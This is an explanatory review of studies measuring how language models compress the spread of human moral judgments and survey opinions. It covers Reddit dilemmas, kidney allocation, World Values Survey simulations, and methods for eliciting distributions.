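*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) takes its cases from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers reply with a verdict and a reason. In one case, a parent of two asks whether it is okay to refuse to pay for their brother's graduate school when they could afford it.

Models have probably read the forum's posts in training, and they tend to side with whoever tells the story. On the original posts, models matched commenters well when over 90 percent supported the narrator, but much less well when over 90 percent condemned the narrator. To address both problems, the researchers had GPT-4o mini retell each post without the forum's typical phrasing, then kept only the 7.2 percent of retellings that it never flagged as resembling forum posts. On these, the models matched commenters about equally well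 in both situations. The final dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, about 32 per dilemma.

Russo and colleagues asked ten models for as many verdicts on each dilemma as there were human judgments, at a temperature of 1. They measured the gap between the share of people who called the conduct acceptable and the share of a model's answers that did. With only two possible verdicts, this gap is the total variation distance.

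The models matched people closely when at least nine in ten commenters agreed, and less closely as agreement fell. On the most evenly divided dilemmas, the GPT models' gap averaged about 0.34, the same as if a model split its answers 84 to 16 where people split 50 to 50. Chance explains only a little of this, since a fair coin tossed 32 times typically misses an even split by about 0.07.

A model that always picked the majority's verdict would have a gap of 0.05 when 95 percent of people agree and 0.45 when 55 percent do. The widening gap therefore shows that models lean heavily towards one verdict, but not that they predict the wrong majority.

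The overall scores are more damaging. The dilemmas are spread evenly over five levels of agreement, from 50–60 percent to 90–100 percent, so a model would have an average gap of about 0.25 if it always picked the majority's verdict, or if it ignored the dilemmas and split its answers evenly every time. The GPT models did little or no better, with gaps between 0.23 and 0.25, because their smaller gaps on the clear cases were offset by larger ones on the divided cases. The other models did worse, with gaps between 0.29 and 0.34.

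Mixing the verdicts of all ten models reduced the gap only to 0.22. Telling models which values people tend to cite helped, but describing a typical commenter's age and gender in the prompt did not.

Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons people and models gave. They used a model to extract the values each reason appealed to, then sorted 3,783 different expressions into 60 values. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, but the models' top ten made up 81.6 percent of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2 percent for people's top ten. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's.

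The difference was smaller within individual dilemmas. On a measure of variety that runs from 0 (every reason cites the same value) to 1 (all values are equally common), people averaged 0.57 and models 0.46. But when Machidon and colleagues had people and models choose principles from a fixed list to explain everyday wrongs, people relied more than the leading models on the most common one, the prohibition of harm. It made up 41.3 percent of people's choices and 34.7 percent of those models' choices. Some of the variety on Reddit may therefore come from people writing freely in their own words. The forum's English-speaking users are also a poor guide to how widely moral reasons vary elsewhere.

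### Hesitation over who gets a kidney

Models' answers also vary less than people's. In one experiment in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, people and models made 14 choices between two patients who differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents. Each model answered the full set 60 times. Overall, 17.31 percent of people's answers went against the majority choice. For the models, the figure ranged from 0.24 percent (Llama 3.3 70B) to 6.19 percent (Claude 3.5 Haiku). In 2024, van Duijn and colleagues reported a similar result for the Moral Machine's dilemmas. Large models mostly shared people's preferences but exaggerated them to near certainty.

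The kidney researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it in nearly every case, and models hardly ever did. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

Researchers trained four models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more from each person. Training made the models flip a coin more often, but more than 60 percent of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice. The models also made a choice in more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. A model can therefore reproduce some of a population's indecision without having learned which cases people find hard.

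In some cases the models contradicted the majority view rather than exaggerating it. When one patient was better on every count, people and models agreed. When the considerations conflicted, most models often chose the patient whom most people had rejected. The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, and less to time spent waiting. Some models also based their choices on a single fact. In another set of comparisons, DeepSeek's two models always chose the younger patient, regardless of that patient's drinking or health.

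Models can also erase disagreement within social groups. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) tested four models in studies with 3,200 human participants, covering 16 demographic identities. They found that models both misrepresent these groups and make their members seem too alike. They also object that naming an identity in a prompt treats it as if it determined what a person thinks. They think these faults come from how developers train models, so newer models trained the same way will share them.

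### Advice when commenters agree

In *Recognition Without Authorization*, van Nuenen (2026) found the opposite pattern on another Reddit forum, r/relationship_advice, where the gap between models and commenters was widest when people agreed most. Four inexpensive models wrote advice for 11,565 posts. Van Nuenen compared each reply with the comment that had the most votes, using word lists to score how strongly each text favoured leaving the partner over staying.

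On 153 posts, many of them about controlling behaviour or infidelity, at least 70 percent of the comments used language about leaving. The top comments on these posts scored 0.87, and the models scored between 0.34 and 0.57. The gap grew from 0.17 to 0.34 as van Nuenen raised the required level of agreement from 50 to 90 percent. One woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone and timed her grocery trips. The top comment told her to start planning her exit, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano suggested couples counselling and a conversation about boundaries.

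The two Reddit studies set the models different tasks.

| | Russo and colleagues | van Nuenen |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Was this conduct acceptable? | None; the model sees only the post |
| Form of answer | One of two verdicts | Free text |
| Compared with | All the commenters' verdicts | The comment with the most votes |
| Largest gap | Where people split evenly | Where people agree most |

A model can hedge when it writes freely, but not when it has to choose between two verdicts. It may also judge that a husband has behaved badly without telling his wife to leave him. Van Nuenen's study uses only the top comment, which removes disagreement among people, so it cannot show whether models hide that disagreement. Voters on this forum also reward blunt advice, so the top comment is probably harsher than what most people would say to a friend.

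The two results are compatible because in both cases the model's answers don't reflect how much people agree. A model that nearly always gives the same verdict on a dilemma will be furthest from people when they divide evenly, while a model whose advice is always cautious will be furthest from them when they agree. Part of the widening gap in van Nuenen's study also comes from how the posts were selected. Requiring more comments in favour of leaving raises the human score, so the gap grows for any model whose advice changes less from post to post.

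The models' caution does not seem to come from uncertainty about the situation. On 891 posts that all four models classified as involving some kind of harm, their advice scored 0.39 for leaving, compared with 0.64 for the top comments. The models can also give more direct advice than they do by default. When van Nuenen told them to reply as a forum commenter would, the gap on leaving shrank by 38 percent in a sample of 500 posts.

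### Several views in one answer

Cautious advice may present several views instead of suppressing them. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, make this argument about post-training in general. A base model asked the same question many times gives varied replies, some irrelevant or unhelpful. A post-trained model's replies are longer and more alike, but each covers points that were scattered across several of the base model's. On this account, most of the apparent loss of variety comes from removing bad answers and combining good ones.

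Counting different answers would miss disagreement presented within a single reply, so Lake and colleagues also labelled replies that give both sides. A base model might produce five replies in favour of a proposal and five against, while a post-trained model produces ten that each present both sides. Those ten replies are nearly identical, but someone who reads only one of them learns that there are two sides, unlike someone who reads only one base-model reply.

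This is a good defence of free-text answers, and it may apply to some of the advice that van Nuenen collected. It does not apply to the dilemmas or the kidney cases, where the model had to choose one option, or to surveys that ask for a single number. A reply that gives both sides also leaves out how many people hold each view, so it reads the same whether the public splits 50 to 50 or 95 to 5.

### The effect of instruction training

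Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tried to find out when in a model's training the variety disappears. Ziaei wrote descriptions of real World Values Survey respondents in 12 countries, each about 60 words long. Each description gave the person's age, sex, country and religion, how much they trust others, how active they are in their community, and roughly where they fall on the two axes of the cultural map. Models then answered six survey questions as that person, giving a single number for each. The questions covered the importance of family, women as political leaders, confidence in religious institutions and in the government, homosexuality, and wife-beating.

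The test used 10,000 respondent-question pairs. Ziaei calculated the dispersion ratio for each question in each country, then averaged the results. The temperature was 0, so each description produced the model's most likely answer.

Ziaei followed one model, Meta's base model Llama 3.1 70B, through post-training. The Allen Institute for AI post-trained it in three stages and published the version from each stage under the name Tulu 3. The first stage used example conversations, the second used pairs of better and worse answers, and the third used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Ziaei also trained the second-stage version further on 100,000 real survey answers to 15 other questions.

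| | Exact answers | Dispersion ratio | WEIRD countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| First stage (example conversations) | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Second stage (better and worse answers) | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Third stage (reinforcement learning) | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Second stage plus survey answers | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

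The ratio halved at the first stage, while the share of exact answers rose by less than one percentage point. A difference between WEIRD and other countries appeared at the same stage. Training on survey answers made the model the most accurate of the 16 that Ziaei tested, but reduced its spread further. Without survey training, other post-trained models had ratios between 0.58 (GPT-4o) and 0.87 (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Meta's instruction-trained version of the same base model had a ratio of 0.71, so the loss of spread depends on how a developer trains the model.

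The survey-trained model kept 11 percent of the spread for Nigeria, 16 percent for Ethiopia and 25 percent for Kenya, but between 70 and 87 percent for the five WEIRD countries. Britain's 87 percent is probably too high because the survey there left out the question about wife-beating, on which the model kept none of the spread in any other country. Including that question at 0 would lower Britain's average to about 73 percent.

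On whether wife-beating is justifiable, the model predicted 1, "never justifiable", for all 1,544 respondents. It was right 79 percent of the time because that is the most common human answer. But Kenyans averaged 3.44 on the ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 2.95. A campaign against domestic violence would need to know that many Kenyans find wife-beating at least sometimes justifiable, and it would not learn this from the model.

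### How much spread a good predictor loses

A ratio below 1 is not in itself evidence of bias, for a reason that has nothing to do with language models. The law of total variance divides the variance of people's answers into two parts:

total variance = variance between group averages + average variance within groups

Suppose a population consists of two equal groups whose average answers are 3 and 7, with a standard deviation of 2 within each group. Both averages are 2 away from the overall average of 5, so the variance between groups is 2² = 4. The variance within groups is also 2² = 4, and the total is 8. A predictor that knows only which group a person belongs to can do no better than to predict 3 for everyone in the first group and 7 for everyone in the second. These predictions have a variance of 4, so the dispersion ratio is

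√(4 / 8) = 0.71

The predictor has lost 29 percent of the spread without any bias. It predicts the average of both groups correctly, and no other rule based on the same information would have a smaller average squared error. In general, the best ratio for such a predictor is the square root of the share of variance that its information explains. If a description explains a tenth of the variance, the ratio is √0.1, or 0.32.

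Ziaei's descriptions explain about that much. Ziaei compared survey respondents who fit the same description and estimated that the best possible predictor of their average answers would have a ratio of 0.31. The survey-trained model's ratio of 0.50 is therefore too high for a model that makes one best guess per person. The comparison varies greatly by country.

| | Best predictor | Survey-trained model |
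|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Germany | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Brazil | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Indonesia | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Kenya | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Ethiopia | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Nigeria | 0.31 | 0.11 |

For Americans and Germans, the model's answers vary about twice as much as the descriptions justify, so much of what looks like preserved disagreement must be error. Its answers vary less than the best predictor's only in Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria. The descriptions are about as informative in these three countries as in the WEIRD ones, so lack of information cannot explain the difference.

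Even the African shortfall may be partly harmless. The best predictor in the table gives each group's average, but a model at temperature 0 gives its most probable answer. If 1 is the most common answer in every group, a model that always answers 1 has a ratio of 0 even though it correctly predicts every group's most common answer. Large majorities make this more likely. The model's accuracy was higher in Nigeria, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Bangladesh than in any of the WEIRD countries, which suggests that people there agreed more on these six questions.

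The same reasoning weakens the case against instruction training. The base model's ratio of 1.22 was about four times what its information could support, so its answers varied a lot without tracking the differences between people. The first stage removed some of this noise, and the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.93 points. But the predicted distributions also moved further from the real ones, with the average Wasserstein distance rising from 0.52 to 0.71 points. The base model was therefore better for estimating the whole distribution, though worse at predicting individuals. Ziaei also had to give the base model a different prompt because it does not take chat instructions, and this may have affected its answers.

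### What temperature can restore

Sampling a model's answers tests flattening more fairly than taking its single best guess. If the model's probabilities matched the real split among people who fit each description, sampling at a temperature of 1 would reproduce the whole spread of answers, both within and between groups. The ratio would then be 1, no matter how little of the spread the descriptions explained.

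Ziaei raised the temperature from 0 to 1 in two survey-trained models, but the spread of answers barely increased. For the Tulu model, only 3.7 percent of the answers changed, and the ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.51. For a smaller Qwen model, it rose from 0.62 to 0.65. The Tulu model was therefore almost certain of nearly every answer, although it was right only 57.9 percent of the time. The law of total variance cannot explain this result, which is the strongest evidence of flattening in the study.

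This result is evidence only about survey training, because Ziaei did not repeat the test on the models from the earlier stages. Ordinary post-trained models seem to keep more of the spread of human judgments in their probabilities. On the Reddit dilemmas, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced the average gap from 0.29 to 0.23 for OpenAI's o1 and from 0.41 to 0.29 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither study tested temperatures above 1.

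One of Ziaei's attempted remedies shows how training can remove disagreement. To bring the small Qwen model's answers closer to the real distribution, Ziaei rewarded each answer according to how many people in the country had given it. If 60 percent of people say yes and 40 percent say no, "yes" earns the full reward of 1 and "no" earns 40/60, or 0.67. A model that copies the real split therefore earns 0.87 on average, while one that always says yes earns 1. After this training, the model's ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.21. Ordinary post-training could have a similar effect if most of the people who rate answers prefer the same view, though this experiment does not test that.

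Ziaei also tried adding variety afterwards. Taking 5 percent of the answers from the untrained Qwen model raised the Tulu model's ratio from 0.51 to 0.62 on held-out data, and Nigeria's from 0.13 to 0.36. When Ziaei asked GPT-4o to state a probability for each answer and then drew from those probabilities, its ratio rose from 0.61 to 1.34, which is too high, and its accuracy fell by 12 percentage points. On wife-beating, the ratio rose from 0 to 1.02, so GPT-4o could represent disagreement on that question even though its direct answers showed none.

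### Ordinary statistical predictors

If a lack of information causes much of the compression, conventional statistical methods should produce it too. Two 2026 studies made this comparison, and both found that conventional methods do.

In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), Ku, Liu and colleagues used a survey of 1,206 people in Taiwan. They gave three language models each person's answers to 28 questions, along with five demographic facts and the overall results, and asked them to predict the person's answers to 14 other questions, mostly about politics. For comparison, they trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the same answers and demographic facts, and fitted a simpler model, a logistic regression, to the demographic facts alone.

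Huang and Lee (2026) did something similar in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement*, with 340 Americans and two questions about vaccines. Their language models and their statistical model, an ordered logit, used the same six facts about each person, such as age, education and party. They reported ratios of variances, so the table gives the square roots, which are comparable with dispersion ratios.

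| Questions | Statistical predictors | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese politics | Random forest 0.72; logistic regression 0.38 | Gemma 3 0.67; Qwen 3.5 0.84; gpt-oss 0.85 |
| Are vaccines safe? | Ordered logit 0.84 | GPT-5.4-mini 0.51; Gemini 3 Flash 0.95; Claude Sonnet 4.6 1.28 |
| Confidence in federal oversight of vaccines | Ordered logit 0.91 | GPT-5.4-mini 0.49; Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.84; Gemini 3 Flash 0.87 |

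All the statistical predictors compressed the spread, and the one with the least information compressed it most. Several language models compressed it less. Only GPT-5.4-mini preserved far less of it than the statistical predictor it was compared with, so severe compression seems to be a fault of particular models.

Ku and colleagues also removed the tendency to refuse requests from their three models to test whether safety training causes the compression. The ratio rose slightly for gpt-oss, from 0.85 to 0.90, but fell for Qwen, from 0.84 to 0.76, and for Gemma, from 0.67 to 0.45. Refusal training is therefore not a general cause, though removing refusals leaves the rest of post-training in place.

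A higher ratio didn't make the language models better predictors. In Taiwan, the random forest gave the exact answer 58.3 percent of the time and the best language model 52.1 percent, although the random forest had the advantage of learning from other respondents' answers to the same questions. On vaccine safety, Claude Sonnet 4.6's predictions were more spread out than the real answers because it predicted that 34 percent of respondents would disagree that vaccines are safe, when only 4 percent did. Its errors were much larger for Republicans than for Democrats, so it probably exaggerated a real difference between the parties.

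The models also missed people who had not taken a side, as in the kidney cases. A quarter of the respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that vaccines are safe. Claude predicted that answer for 5 percent of them, Gemini for 1 percent and GPT-5.4-mini for nobody. The dispersion ratio can't detect this error, because the ratio rises when a model moves undecided people to both ends of the scale.

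## Asking a model for the spread of answers

Ziaei's test on wife-beating showed that a model's stated probabilities can represent disagreement even when its direct answers contain none. Some researchers conclude that models have learned much more about human disagreement than their single answers show, and that the way to recover that knowledge is to ask for the whole distribution of answers. The evidence mostly supports them on how a population divides overall, but it is much weaker on which people hold which view.

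### Five ways to get a distribution

The most common method is repeated sampling, at a temperature above zero so that the replies can vary.

When the answer is a single letter or number, researchers can get much the same information from token probabilities in one request as from repeated sampling, because sampling at a temperature of 1 estimates those probabilities. This only works if the developer gives them access to the probabilities.

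With personas, the variety comes from describing a different person in each prompt.

A researcher can also ask for stated proportions. The model then writes, in ordinary text, its estimate of the share of people who choose each option.

Finally, a researcher can ask the model for only the mean and standard deviation of people's answers and build the distribution from them. Dillion and colleagues used a truncated normal curve, a bell curve cut off at both ends of the answer scale. They drew 1,000 numbers from the curve and rounded each to the nearest available answer.

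The following example uses invented numbers. Researchers ask people whether a parent may read a teenager's private messages, on a scale from 1 (never acceptable) to 5 (always acceptable). They then ask a model for its own verdict 100 times, and it answers 2 in 90 cases and 3 in the other 10. Next, they ask it to estimate the share of people who give each answer. Last, they ask it to estimate the mean and standard deviation of people's answers, and it replies with 2.75 and 1.5.

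| | People | Repeated sampling | Stated proportions | Mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (never) | 30% | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 90% | 25% | 29% |
| 3 | 10% | 10% | 20% | 32% |
| 4 | 25% | 0% | 25% | 23% |
| 5 (always) | 15% | 0% | 10% | 7% |
| Total variation distance | | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Wasserstein distance, in steps | | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Repeated sampling misses everyone who answered 1, 4 or 5. They make up 70 percent of the population, so the total variation distance is 0.70. The stated proportions are too low at 1 (by 10 points) and at 5 (by 5 points), which gives a distance of 0.15.

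The last column (rounded) shows a weakness of the truncated curve. The model's mean and standard deviation are almost exactly right, since the real values are 2.75 and 1.48. But a bell curve has only one peak, and here it falls on the answer that people give least often. Cutting off the ends also narrows the spread, to a standard deviation of only 1.08. The method therefore works better for questions on which most people roughly agree than for questions that split people into two camps.

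### Describing a distribution and simulating it

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2025), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, found that models describe a distribution of opinions more accurately than they simulate one. In their first test, they told the model the probability that a biased coin lands heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for "H" and "T" were often far from the stated odds. When the model wrote a sequence of 30 flips or stated the odds, its results were much closer.

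Meister and colleagues then tested five models on real opinions, using 100 contentious questions from OpinionQA, 100 from GlobalOpinionQA, and a new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. The models had to reproduce the answers of particular groups, such as Republicans or women. Some prompts only named the group, while others also gave the group's real answers to the five most similar questions. The table shows the average total variation distance over both kinds of prompt.

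| | Stated proportions | Sequence of 30 answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Anthropic's Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Meister and colleagues tested three models using token probabilities, and all three did worse than an even spread over the options, which would have scored 0.363 (lower is better), because they put nearly all the probability on one or two options. Rescaling the probabilities with a temperature setting lowered GPT-4's score to 0.273, but Llama's only to 0.469. Santurkar and colleagues and Durmus and colleagues also relied on token probabilities, so their studies probably understated what the models had learned about each group.

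Part of the gap between the first two columns is noise from sampling only 30 answers. Even 30 draws from the true distribution would have missed it by 0.115 on average. A rough calculation, which treats this noise as independent of the model's other errors, suggests that perfect sampling from GPT-3.5's stated proportions would have scored about 0.31, almost the same as its sequences. For Opus, the same calculation gives about 0.25, well below the 0.325 its sequences scored. So Opus was worse at simulating the distribution than at describing it, but GPT-3.5 may not have been. For researchers who need simulated respondents, Meister and colleagues recommend asking the model for the proportions and sampling from them with an ordinary random-number program.

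People also attempted the task for the American questions and the books, with four estimates for each question. For both people and models, some of the prompts included the group's real answers to similar questions.

| | Total variation distance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, stated proportions | 0.204 |
| Opus, stated proportions | 0.219 |
| Llama 3 70B, stated proportions | 0.225 |
| Haiku, stated proportions | 0.235 |
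| GPT-4, sequence of 30 answers | 0.237 |
| People | 0.250 |
| GPT-3.5, stated proportions | 0.259 |

Meister and colleagues find this unimpressive. Americans are known to misjudge what supporters of the other party think, and no social scientist would publish a survey made up of people's guesses about one another. That is a fair objection to replacing surveys with models, but an official who has no survey and would otherwise guess could still do better by using one of the four models that beat the human estimates.

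### Moral scenarios

Dillion and colleagues applied these methods to moral judgments, using the 144 American scenarios on which GPT-5's verdicts had closely followed people's average ratings. They also tried a longer prompt, which asked about the shape of the distribution as well as its mean and spread, and a hybrid that averaged the stated proportions with the truncated curve. The table gives total variation distances.

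| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 | Qwen-3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Stated proportions | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Longer prompt | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hybrid | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.39 |

Repeated sampling did worst for every model. The best alternative varied by model and roughly halved the distance. Stated proportions and the hybrid tied for best for GPT-5, the hybrid was best for GPT-4o mini, and the mean and standard deviation worked best for GPT-3.5 and Qwen, though the longer prompt did even better for Qwen on Wasserstein distance. The weaker models seem to give two numbers more reliably than nine probabilities that must add up to 1.

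Even with a second attempt, Qwen produced a usable set of nine probabilities for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. On the 73 scenarios for which every method worked, Qwen's stated proportions were 1.95 steps from people's answers, compared with 1.10 for repeated sampling. The stated proportions did slightly better on total variation distance, which ignores how far apart answers are, so when they assigned people to the wrong answer, it was often far from the right one.

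On the researchers' 72 new scenarios, GPT-5's stated proportions had a distance of 0.31, only a little worse than its overall figure, so it was not simply recalling published results.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to repeated sampling because the American half of the study sampled the model's own ratings, not its estimates of other people's. A model certain of its own view would give the same answer every time, whatever it had learned about other people's views. The international half avoids this problem by asking the model for a random participant's answer.

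### Family values around the world

Repeated sampling still performed poorly with the question changed in this way. Dillion and colleagues combined the 32 countries into one global sample and compared the methods on the 36 questions about family and gender roles.

| | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Personas | not tested | 0.37 |
| Longer prompt | 0.28 | 0.35 |
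| Mean and standard deviation | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Hybrid | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Stated proportions | 0.13 | 0.24 |

About 13 percent of the answers in GPT-4.1's stated proportions would have to change to match the real distribution, a quarter of the figure for repeated sampling. Errors for single countries were larger, since mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in a global total. With the best method chosen for each country, GPT-4.1's total variation distance (the share of answers that would have to change) ranged from 0.15 for India to 0.32 for Taiwan. These figures slightly understate the error a researcher would face, because picking the best method requires the survey results.

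Like the averages, the distributions showed no simple Western skew. Measured by Wasserstein distance, GPT-4.1 did best for South Africa, Italy and the United States and worst for Japan, France and Taiwan. The gaps in the sample limit this result too.

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models descriptions of real respondents to the American General Social Survey and to the World Values Survey in 63 countries, and asked either for one answer or for a probability for each option. They compared the pooled results with the public's answers using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, asking for probabilities instead of one answer cut the divergence from 0.082 to 0.017 on the American questions and from 0.274 to 0.037 on the international ones. The smallest model, Llama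 3.1 8B, gave invalid replies to 85 percent of the international requests for probabilities, much as Qwen had failed on the moral scenarios.

Simulated answers from newer models are still not a safe substitute for human ones. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorBench*, built distributions from separate predictions for economic games and personality questionnaires. The average dispersion ratio was 0.53 for Claude Opus 5, 0.63 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Any good predictor with limited information would lose some spread, however, and none of the tasks measures moral judgment. Letting a model reason before it answers may narrow the spread further. *Beyond Averages* (2026) reports this effect in simulated survey answers, apparently because the model commits to one justification.

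### Why personas do worse

Personas did better than repeated sampling on the family questions but worse than most of the direct methods. One reason is that a model can infer little about a particular person's views from a few demographic facts. Llama's answers correlated only weakly (0.28) with those of the participants it played. Its mean squared error was 1.84, while the published statistics imply that predicting the overall average of 2.86 for every participant would have produced an error of about 1.55.

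By squared error, Llama simulated people from Iceland, Germany and the Netherlands most accurately, and people from India, Slovenia, Thailand, the Philippines and South Africa least accurately.

| | Squared error for individuals | Average correlation for individuals | Distance for the whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 1.38 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Germany | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| United States | 1.70 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
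| South Africa | 2.12 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| India | 2.58 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

The last column gives the total variation distance for the method that worked best in each country, which was personas for Iceland and Germany and the hybrid for the other three. India had the worst result for individuals and the best for the country as a whole. Both can be true because squared error is higher where people's answers are more spread out, and a model can estimate that spread well without being able to predict which Indians hold which view. Personas failed more clearly in South Africa, where the correlation was also low.

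Chen and colleagues found that personas added nothing to what demographic facts already predict. They built a lookup table that takes a person's demographic details and returns the most common answer among similar people in the survey. On the American questions, the table was right 58.9 percent of the time, and no model beat it. On the international questions, the table scored 38.8 percent, while models that gave single answers scored between 17 and 25 percent. The table can serve as a benchmark for the models, but it can't predict answers to a new question because it needs survey data on the question being asked.

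Identity also shaped the models' answers more than it shapes people's opinions. Political views account for about 10 percent of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 percent of the variation in the models' answers. Meister and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind in their book survey. Models playing Democrats answered "very likely" 25 percent of the time when asked whether they would read a given book, compared with 12 percent for real Democrats.

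Asking for probabilities did not remove the exaggeration. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the American questions, it was slightly greater with probabilities than with single answers. A model can get the overall split right and still be wrong about every group. Suppose 60 percent of one half of a country accept divorce and 40 percent of the other half do. A model that predicts 90 and 10 percent gets the national figure of 50 percent right, but puts the gap between the halves at 80 percentage points instead of 20. Finding out whose judgments a model predicts therefore requires checking its distributions for each group.

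### Predicting disagreement and predicting error

A model that can predict where people disagree could at least flag contested questions for its users. Dillion and colleagues asked three OpenAI models to estimate the standard deviation of people's ratings for each of the 144 moral scenarios. The estimates correlated with the actual standard deviations at 0.53 for GPT-5, 0.35 for GPT-4o mini and 0.32 for GPT-3.5. GPT-5 more accurately predicted which scenarios people would find confusing, with a correlation of 0.81.

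GPT-5's estimates are therefore a fair guide to which scenarios divide people, but they need correcting. The published statistics imply that the estimates varied almost twice as much across scenarios as the real standard deviations did.

The models were much worse at estimating their own accuracy. After rating each scenario, they gave a confidence score from 1 to 7. GPT-5's confidence was unrelated to how far its rating was from people's average (a correlation of −0.02). GPT-3.5 made slightly smaller errors when it was more confident, and GPT-4o mini made slightly larger ones. On the family questions, Llama's confidence weakly predicted its errors in individual countries, while GPT-4.1's confidence did not predict its errors.

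Confidence scores were lower on scenarios where people disagreed more, especially for GPT-5. When GPT-5 was more confident, its stated proportions were closer to people's answers (a correlation of −0.39 between confidence and total variation distance), perhaps because a distribution is easier to predict when nearly everyone agrees. GPT-3.5's proportions were further from people's answers when it was more confident. A low score is therefore some evidence that people disagree about a scenario, but a model can be confident and still get their average answer wrong.

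### Forecasting a country's answers

A researcher can also improve a model's predictions without asking for a distribution, by asking what someone else would answer. Wedgwood and colleagues tested this with four models and 101 questions from the World Values Survey. They used 13 pairs of a language and a country:

- Arabic for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco
- English for Britain, Kenya and the United States
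- Spanish for Argentina, Colombia and Mexico
- French for Canada, Hindi for India, Russian for Russia and Chinese for China

The table shows the average distance between a model's answer and the distribution of people's answers. The "no country" column shows this distance when the model is asked the plain question in English.

| | No country | User mentions country | Persona | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
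| GPT-5.4 | 0.343 | 0.336 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.366 | 0.324 | 0.309 | 0.291 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.317 | 0.324 | 0.297 | 0.283 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.312 | 0.292 | 0.291 | 0.293 |

Three of the four models came closest to the real answers when the prompt asked for a forecast. For Claude, it made no difference whether the prompt asked for a forecast, assigned a persona or just mentioned the user's country. Gemini's result is less reliable than the others because the model gave usable forecasts for only 79 percent of the questions. Most of the missing forecasts were due to refusals in Arabic, Russian and Hindi.

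Even GPT-5.4's distance fell by only about a fifth. Some of the remaining distance comes from comparing single answers with the varied answers of a divided public. In Dillion and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1's normalized Wasserstein distance was between 0.08 and 0.14 in every country when it stated proportions or contributed to a hybrid. The surveys and models differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest researchers should ask for a forecast and a distribution together.

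Forecasting helped most for countries whose answers are far from the models' defaults. Three of the models improved most for Jordan, and there were also large improvements for Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia. GPT-5.4 improved by only 0.010 for Britain, 0.018 for Canada and 0.025 for the United States, while Qwen got worse for all three. Wedgwood and colleagues infer that models handle large, familiar contrasts between countries better than fine distinctions between similar ones.

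The effect of forecasting also varied by subject. For GPT-5.4, it reduced the distance by 0.187 on religion and science and by 0.111 on work and economic fairness, but by 0.076 on morality and general outlook. Questions about trust in institutions, fair elections, corruption and the essentials of democracy remained hard. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions and failed to predict the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report. It had learned that Jordanians are more religious than Canadians, a difference many people write about, but seemed not to have learned the more specific facts that questions about institutions require.

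Wedgwood and colleagues tested three models built for particular languages, one each for Arabic, Russian and Hindi. None forecast its own region's answers better than GPT-5.4 or Gemini did, and the Arabic model's forecasts moved away from the real answers.

### Sampling the values behind a verdict

Russo and colleagues kept the single verdicts and varied the reasons behind them. Their four-step method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, uses the 60 values they had found in Reddit users' explanations of their verdicts on everyday conflicts.

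1. The researchers count how often people appeal to each value across all the dilemmas.
2. They adjust these frequencies for each topic, using a Dirichlet distribution, a standard tool for generating sets of shares that add up to 1. A setting limits how far a topic can depart from the overall pattern.
3. For each human judgment on a dilemma, a program draws a profile of a few values from the topic's frequencies and gives each value a weight.
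4. The model judges the dilemma once for each profile, and the researchers count the verdicts.

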